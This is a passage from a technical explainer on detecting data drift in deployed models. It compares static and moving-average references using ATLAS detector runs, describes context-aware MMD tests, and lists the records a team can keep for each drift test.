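The static reference performed badly because normal runs differed from one another far more than blocks within a run did. Adjusting it for the number of simultaneous collisions raised the false alarm rate further, to 14–19%, so correcting for one known source of variation was not enough.

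The moving-average result is optimistic for a deployed model because Wang updated the average only with blocks known to be normal, as if a person had checked each one. A team that updates its reference automatically may add faulty data. Comparing blocks with a reference from the same run can also miss a fault that lasts for the whole run, because the fault affects every block equally. In one run, for example, all 2.35 million recorded events carried an error flag from part of the detector.

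A team can test each batch against a recent reference to detect sudden changes, and test less often against the original reference to detect slow drift. It should add data to the recent reference only after checking the model's performance on that data.

### Allowing for expected changes

Sometimes a team knows which changes to expect. Cobb and Van Looveren (2022), in *Context-Aware Drift Detection*, give the example of a wildlife camera that records different animals by day and by night. A batch of night images differs from the full reference sample, but this is normal. An owl at noon is not. They call the time of day the context, c, and test the null hypothesis

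q(x | c) = p(x | c)

for the contexts that occur in the batch. The distribution of c itself may change freely.

One version of MMD mainly compares inputs with similar contexts. If a batch contains only night images, ordinary shuffling would be invalid because it would mix day images into the batch. The test therefore uses a classifier trained to estimate, from the context alone, the probability that an observation belongs to the batch, and reassigns observations at random according to these probabilities.

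In simulations, even a slight narrowing of the range of contexts made ordinary two-sample tests reject far too often, while the new test kept the intended false alarm rate. A simpler method selects reference examples whose contexts match those of the batch. It controlled false alarms when the context was a single number such as the time, though it had less power than the new test. It failed to control them when the context was the model's predicted probabilities for six classes.

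A context-aware test doesn't account for harm caused by a change in the context itself. If the model is less accurate at night and the share of night images doubles, the overall error rate rises but the null hypothesis remains true. The test also needs reference data for every context in the batch, so it can't be used on images from the first snowfall if the reference data has no snow. *WATCH* (2025) uses a different approach to adaptive monitoring, based on conformal martingales that give observations unequal weights.

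### What to record

Suppose that a shift is present on 1% of days, and a daily test has 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. Only about 14% of its alarms are then genuine. To estimate this percentage for its own system, a team needs records of days without alarms as well. For each test, it should record:

- the version, size, dates and sampling method of the reference sample
- the versions of the model, the representation and the test settings
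- the batch's size, start and end times, context and any excluded inputs
- the statistic, the threshold and the p-value or wealth, whether or not the test rejected
- any other tests on the same batch
- what the team later found, including labels, the cause and any action taken

Recording the reference version lets the team identify alarms that may share the same sampling error. If the team also keeps old reference samples and suspicious batches, it can later retest those batches against the original reference or fresh data from p.

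Missing records can leave an alarm unexplained. In one ATLAS run, Wang's detector flagged 79 of 140 supposedly normal blocks, compared with 26 in 29 other runs from the same period. A mid-run change in the settings that select which collisions to store could explain the difference, but the public data do not contain enough information to identify the cause.
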